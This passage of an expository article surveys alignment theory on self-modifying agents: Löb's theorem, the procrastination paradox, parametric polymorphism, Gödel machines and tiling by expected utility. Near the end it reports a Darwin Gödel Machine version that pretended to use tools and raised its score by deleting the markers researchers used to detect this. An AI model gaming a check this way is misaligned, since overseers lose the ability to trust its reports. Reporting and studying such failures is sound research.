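1   for all a, Do'(a) → □Safe(a)      the successor's code
2   for all a, □Safe(a) → Safe(a)     trust in S
3   for all a, Do'(a) → Safe(a)       from 1 and 2
4   Safe(b)                           from 3
```

S can prove line 1 from the successor's code. Line 2 is the reflection schema, applied to statements about safety. The first agent's builders relied on the same argument. They were justified in assuming line 2 if they had good reason to believe S is sound, but their agent cannot repeat the argument inside S.

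If S proved line 2, it would also prove "if S proves that all actions are safe, then all actions are safe". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that all actions are safe. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, this would make the default the worst possible choice.

The downward reflection rule does not help, because it applies only after S has proved □Safe(a), and the agent has to decide about b before the successor has proved anything. The agent could instead prove separately that each action the successor might take is safe, but then it would be doing the successor's work. Similarly, anyone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program. The Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the requirement that trust should not depend on predicting the successor's individual actions.

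A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent does not want to change it in its successors, so the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor. A successor may be the agent itself tomorrow, with its code unchanged. An agent that cannot approve of an identical successor therefore cannot approve of its own future decisions.

Weaver describes a version of the problem in which the successor only proves theorems. A machine builds an assistant that reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A, a sentence the machine is allowed to act on. The machine can now conclude □A (that A is provable in S), but not A itself. To get A, it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it has already established that the check will succeed. If the machine has only proved that an astronomically long proof of A exists, it cannot carry out this check.

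One could let the machine act on □A whenever it may act on A. This solves both cases, but not one in which the machine has proved only "A or □A". Deleting every □ from its theorems would be worse, because it can turn a true theorem into a false statement. Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1". Without the two references to proving, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

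A more general permission fails completely. Suppose an action is permitted if it is safe or if S proves that it is permitted:

```
Permitted(a) ↔ Safe(a) or □Permitted(a)
```

The definition implies □Permitted(a) → Permitted(a), so by Löb's theorem S proves that every action is permitted, however dangerous. A chain of permissions therefore need not lead to a proof of safety, even though it looks as if it must. Henkin's sentence is also provable by Löb's theorem.

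### The ladder

An agent can trust a successor whose system is weaker than its own. Let T0 be an ordinary system, such as Peano arithmetic or set theory. Let T(n+1) be T(n) with an extra axiom for each formula P(x):

```
for all x, if T(n) proves P(x), then P(x)
```

This is a progression like Turing's and Feferman's, with the agents moving down it. An agent that starts with T3 gets this far:

1. The T3 agent has trust in T2 as an axiom, so it can approve a successor that uses T2.
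2. The T2 agent can approve a successor that uses T1.
3. The T1 agent can approve a successor that uses T0.
4. The T0 agent has no such axiom and cannot approve another successor by this argument.

Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts with T(7) and can rewrite itself seven times. If T(0) is set theory and a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, every T(n) is consistent. Starting with the axioms of T(n) for every finite n only postpones the problem. Such an agent could give its first successor T(1,000,000), but later successors would have to count down from a million.

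Each generation can also prove fewer theorems than the one before. If T0 is Peano arithmetic, it can prove Goodstein's theorem separately for each starting number. T1 can prove the full theorem because it assumes that whatever T0 proves is true. The successor of a T1 agent uses T0, so it cannot prove the full theorem.

### The procrastination paradox

The countdown would be unnecessary if an agent could trust its own system. But a system T whose axioms include trust in T itself is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show how this kind of trust affects an ordinary decision.

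An agent has the goal that a certain button is pressed at some time, no matter when. Each day it presses the button unless T proves that it will press it on a later day. Let Press(t) mean that the agent presses the button on day t, and Later(t) that it presses it on some day after t. On day t, the agent can reason:

```
1   Press(t+1) or □Later(t+1)      the agent's code
2   □Later(t+1) → Later(t+1)       trust in T
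3   Press(t+1) or Later(t+1)       from 1 and 2
4   Later(t)                       from 3
```

Line 4 follows because day t+1 and every day after it come after day t. The agent has proved that it will press the button later, so it does nothing today. It finds the same proof each day and never presses the button, so the statement it proves each day is false.

Fallenstein and Soares stress that this reasoning does not depend on the details of formal logic, only on enough trust in the successor's reasoning. In their view, the Löbian obstacle saves an agent based on ordinary set theory, because without line 2 the agent cannot justify waiting and so presses the button.

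Agents on the ladder eventually do the sensible thing and press the button. The agents using T3, T2 and T1 each wait because they trust the next theory down. If all later agents use T0, the first of them presses the button because it cannot prove that a later one will. To prove that, T0 would have to prove that there is some sentence it does not prove. This would amount to proving its own consistency, which T0 cannot do if it is consistent.

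### An infinite descending chain

The sequence of systems ends because their numbers decrease. We could try to number them upwards instead, so that T(0) trusts T(1), T(1) trusts T(2), and so on without end. In the simplest version, T(n) is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that T(n+1) is consistent.

All these systems are inconsistent. Let C be the statement that every T(n) is inconsistent, and suppose that Peano arithmetic proves C. Then each T(n) also proves C, and so proves that T(n+1) is inconsistent. This contradicts the extra axiom of T(n), so every T(n) is inconsistent and C is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument, so it proves "if C is provable, then C". By Löb's theorem it proves C, and since Peano arithmetic is sound, C is true.

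Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, avoids this by adding a condition to the axiom. T(n) is now Peano arithmetic plus:

```
if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in set theory,
then T(n+1) is consistent
```

If set theory is consistent, every n meets the condition. T(n) can check that its own n meets it, and then proves that T(n+1) is consistent. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that every n meets the condition, so it can no longer prove that each system proves the next one consistent, and the argument for C fails.

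The proof that the new systems are consistent uses Gödel's second theorem to advantage:

1. Suppose set theory is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in it. Then the extra axiom of T(n) adds nothing to Peano arithmetic. T(n−1) is equivalent to Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on up to T(0). These systems form a finite ladder, and set theory proves that each of them is consistent.
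2. Set theory therefore proves "if set theory is inconsistent, then T(0) is consistent".
3. Suppose now that T(0) really is inconsistent. Set theory can verify this, and by step 2 it then proves that set theory is consistent. By the second theorem, set theory is inconsistent.

So if set theory is consistent, T(0) is too. If T(n) is consistent, so is T(n+1), because otherwise T(n) would prove both that T(n+1) is consistent and that it is inconsistent. Every system is therefore consistent, so all the extra axioms are true and the systems are sound.

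Trust in consistency is enough for goals about what must never happen. Take the statement that the world is not destroyed at any time t, and suppose a computer could check this for each t. If the statement were false, it would fail at some particular t, and T(n+1) could prove that failure. T(n+1) would then be inconsistent if it also proved the statement. All of this can be proved in T(n), which also proves that T(n+1) is consistent, so T(n) proves that the statement is true if T(n+1) proves it. An agent with T(n) can therefore approve a successor with T(n+1), and the line of successors never has to end. The systems may become weaker at first, but Fallenstein shows that from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength.

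Fallenstein and Soares outline how to extend this to agents that add up rewards over time. Later rewards have to count for less, so that rewards after a sufficiently distant date can change the total only slightly. A comparison between two plans then becomes a claim about all finite periods, which a computer can check for any one period.

The goal that somebody eventually presses a button is different, because no finite period without a press proves that it has failed. To handle such goals, each system would have to prove that the next one is sound for all statements. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had built such a chain, which was consistent but not sound. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that the systems in any such infinite chain have only non-standard models, so they cannot all be true of the ordinary whole numbers.

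The button example shows why. If the agent on day t uses the system T(t), which trusts T(t+1), the four-line proof still works, so every agent waits. Each of the infinitely many systems proves that a later agent will press the button, which is false.

### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein also proposed a way for an agent to trust a successor with exactly the same system, called parametric polymorphism. The system is Peano arithmetic with a new constant κ, which stands for some unspecified whole number, and one more axiom for each formula P:

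```
if κ > 0 and □P(κ), then P(κ − 1)
```

Here □ stands for provability in this same system. When the agent learns that its successor has proved a statement about κ, it may conclude the same statement about κ − 1, as long as κ is not 0.

The axioms are consistent because they hold for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false and the new axioms are trivially true. Suppose they hold when κ is n. Then everything the system proves is true when κ is n, so P(n) is true whenever the system proves P(κ). This is all the new axioms require when κ is n + 1, so they hold for that value too.

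Let the agent's goal be that the world stays safe for κ steps. Its successor acts only if it can prove that the world will then stay safe for κ more steps. The agent can infer only κ − 1 steps from this proof, but it has already used one step to build the successor, which makes κ in total. If κ is 0, there is nothing to guarantee. The agent can therefore approve an exact copy of itself, and the copy can do the same. Since κ could be any number, the designers can conclude that the world stays safe for as many steps as they like.

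This also prevents procrastination if the goal is to press the button within κ steps. The agent cannot justify waiting because it cannot rule out that κ is 0, which would make the deadline now.

However, such agents hold the odd belief that they might be inconsistent after step κ, as one participant explains in the discussion of the forum post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*. This does not matter to them because their goals do not cover anything after that step. It is an uncomfortable basis for an agent that is supposed to run indefinitely, and κ does not correspond to anything in the agent's surroundings. The post tried to let κ range over infinite ordinals so that the agent would no longer expect an end, but its author found an error in the proof.

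### Notebooks and copies

The forum post *Vingean Reflection* says that the obstacle and the paradox both have technical solutions, and looks for tests that these solutions fail. In one test, an agent runs out of memory and writes the theorems it has proved in a notebook. A week later it reads that it has proved P. It can conclude □P but not P, so the entry is useless unless the agent repeats the proof. Acting on □P as if it were P would solve the notebook problem, but not the problem of approving a successor.

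In another test, an agent faces a hard decision and sees that a copy of itself, in the same situation, has chosen action a. Copying the choice would save a lot of computation. An agent with parametric polymorphism trusts its copy about future decisions, but not about the present one, because the axiom always takes away a step. A comment on the post argues that agents should not simply imitate copies. If they did, somebody could tell the agent that it was about to do a, and the agent would infer that a must be safe and do it, even if no agent had checked a. The post therefore specifies that the copy reached its decision independently.

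The third test is whether the agent chooses to keep running. An agent with a strict safety requirement may prefer to switch itself off if it cannot prove that it will meet the requirement tomorrow. Agents on the infinite chain avoid this by rewriting themselves to use the next system every time they examine their own code. Agents with parametric polymorphism don't need to rewrite themselves.

### Gödel machines

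The best-known design for a program that improves itself by proof, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, predates this research. First described in 2003, it can rewrite any part of its code, including its proof search. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its surroundings, its own program and the rewards it is supposed to collect. While it works on its task, it looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would bring a higher expected reward than keeping the current program and searching further. When it finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite. Schmidhuber accepted that, because of Gödel's theorem, the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful.

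Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as a version of their own agent whose default action is to continue as a Gödel machine. If the machine rewrites itself as another Gödel machine with the same axioms, it cannot prove that these axioms are consistent, so it cannot rule out that the new machine will approve a harmful rewrite. It could choose a successor with weaker axioms, but that leads back to the ladder.

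The second difficulty is that the machine has to prove that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged, but it cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, the unchanged machine could prove any rewrite useful, and by luck it might choose the best one possible. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any action is strictly better than carrying on.

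This argument rules out a general proof that Gödel machines will approve of their successors, but not every rewrite. If a rewrite earns the highest possible reward and any delay would lose some of it, the machine can prove the rewrite is better, whatever the old program would have done. It may also be able to approve a faster version of a routine by proving that both versions give the same results, much as Milawa compares each new checker with Level 1. Neither proof requires the machine to trust its own axioms.

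### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, modifies itself without first proving that a change is an improvement, as the original Gödel machine would have to. It is a coding agent built on a fixed language model. It edits its own code, such as the tools it uses to change files, and tests each new version on a set of programming problems. It archives the working versions and picks the parents of later versions from that archive, so a version with a mediocre score can still lead to better ones. Its score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repair tasks, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

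Löb's theorem does not limit this method, because it relies on test results rather than proofs about all future behaviour. But the method depends on the quality of its tests. In one experiment, the researchers wanted the agent to stop pretending it had used its tools. One version scored highly by removing the markers the researchers used to detect this.

Some critics think that agents never needed a proof of soundness. The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that no reasoner can derive trust in its own reasoning from first principles. Soundness depends on what a system's symbols stand for, so a chess program that does not know about castling will draw false conclusions about the game even if its logic is perfect. On this view, an agent should believe that its logic fits its surroundings, test that belief, and revise it if it fails. It would then accept a successor's proofs for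 the same reason that it accepts its own.

A critic replied in the comments that the post does not explain how this belief changes what the agent does. If it changes nothing, the agent still cannot approve its successor. If the agent can act on the belief, its logic L and the belief together form a larger system, L'. The agent can trust others that use L, but it uses L' itself, so it still cannot trust an exact copy. The author answered that the successor's actions depend only on proofs in L. That is enough for one successor, but a successor that has to approve another one also needs the belief, so each agent again needs a stronger system than its successor's.

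Designers who trust S could avoid the question by giving the agent a fixed permission to build any successor whose code contains the same rule about proofs and the same permission. No agent in the line then has to prove that S is sound, and each acts only on what S proves safe. However, the agents could never justify replacing S with a better system. The permission also works only for prohibitions. If the goal is to press a button, each agent could leave the task to its successor, and the button might never be pressed.

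Defenders of proof can point out that small risks add up. If an agent is 99.9 per cent sure that each rewrite will go well, and failures are independent and irreversible, the chance that 1,000 rewrites all go well is about 37 per cent. But a proof covers only what its axioms describe. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but defend it as the natural tool for reasoning about a successor's code. They expect self-improving systems to use it when they need very high confidence.

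The dispute then depends on whether agents that do not use proofs have similar problems. According to one of the reviews of MIRI's work that Open Philanthropy released in 2016, MIRI believed that obstacles to proof would also be obstacles for practical reasoners, though a reply in the same document said that this did not quite capture its view. Some evidence supports a connection. Critch showed that a form of Löb's theorem applies to reasoners with limited resources. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which replaces proofs with probabilities, is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. But both results concern idealised reasoners, and neither shows that a system trained and tested like the Darwin Gödel Machine would procrastinate.

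### Tiling by expected utility

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, drop the requirement of proof and ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would leave its later decisions unchanged. They build on Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say that an agent trusts a later decision if the agent does not prefer to modify that decision.

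Many agents fail this test for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying loses $10 and gains nothing, so an ordinary agent refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays.

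Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Such an agent pays without having to rewrite itself. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its response to every possible observation at once. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its success depends only on how it behaves. This is because every plan that involves self-modification has an equally good alternative with the same outward behaviour and no modification. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent has planned everything in advance, so it never has to trust a decision it cannot predict.

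In the other version, the agent chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can make it fail to coordinate with itself. For example, an agent might have to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too. Pressing green both times would earn it more, so it would have a reason to modify itself.

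Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such failures do not occur. Under this and several other assumptions, they prove that the agent has no reason to modify itself, even though it does not know what it will do later, only that its later actions will follow the same decision rule. This satisfies the Vingean principle, but it requires that each modification change the response to only one observation. It also requires the agent to value "whatever action turns out to be best" at least as highly as it values the best action once it knows which one that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

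The difficulty is now the agent's confidence in its own judgement, rather than the soundness of a proof system. A more realistic theorem would have to cover agents that have not yet worked out all the consequences of what they know. Demski and colleagues would like to use logical inductors for this, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and an updateless agent bases its decisions on its earliest beliefs. They conjecture that additional coherence rules would solve the problem, but have not proved a tiling theorem for such agents.
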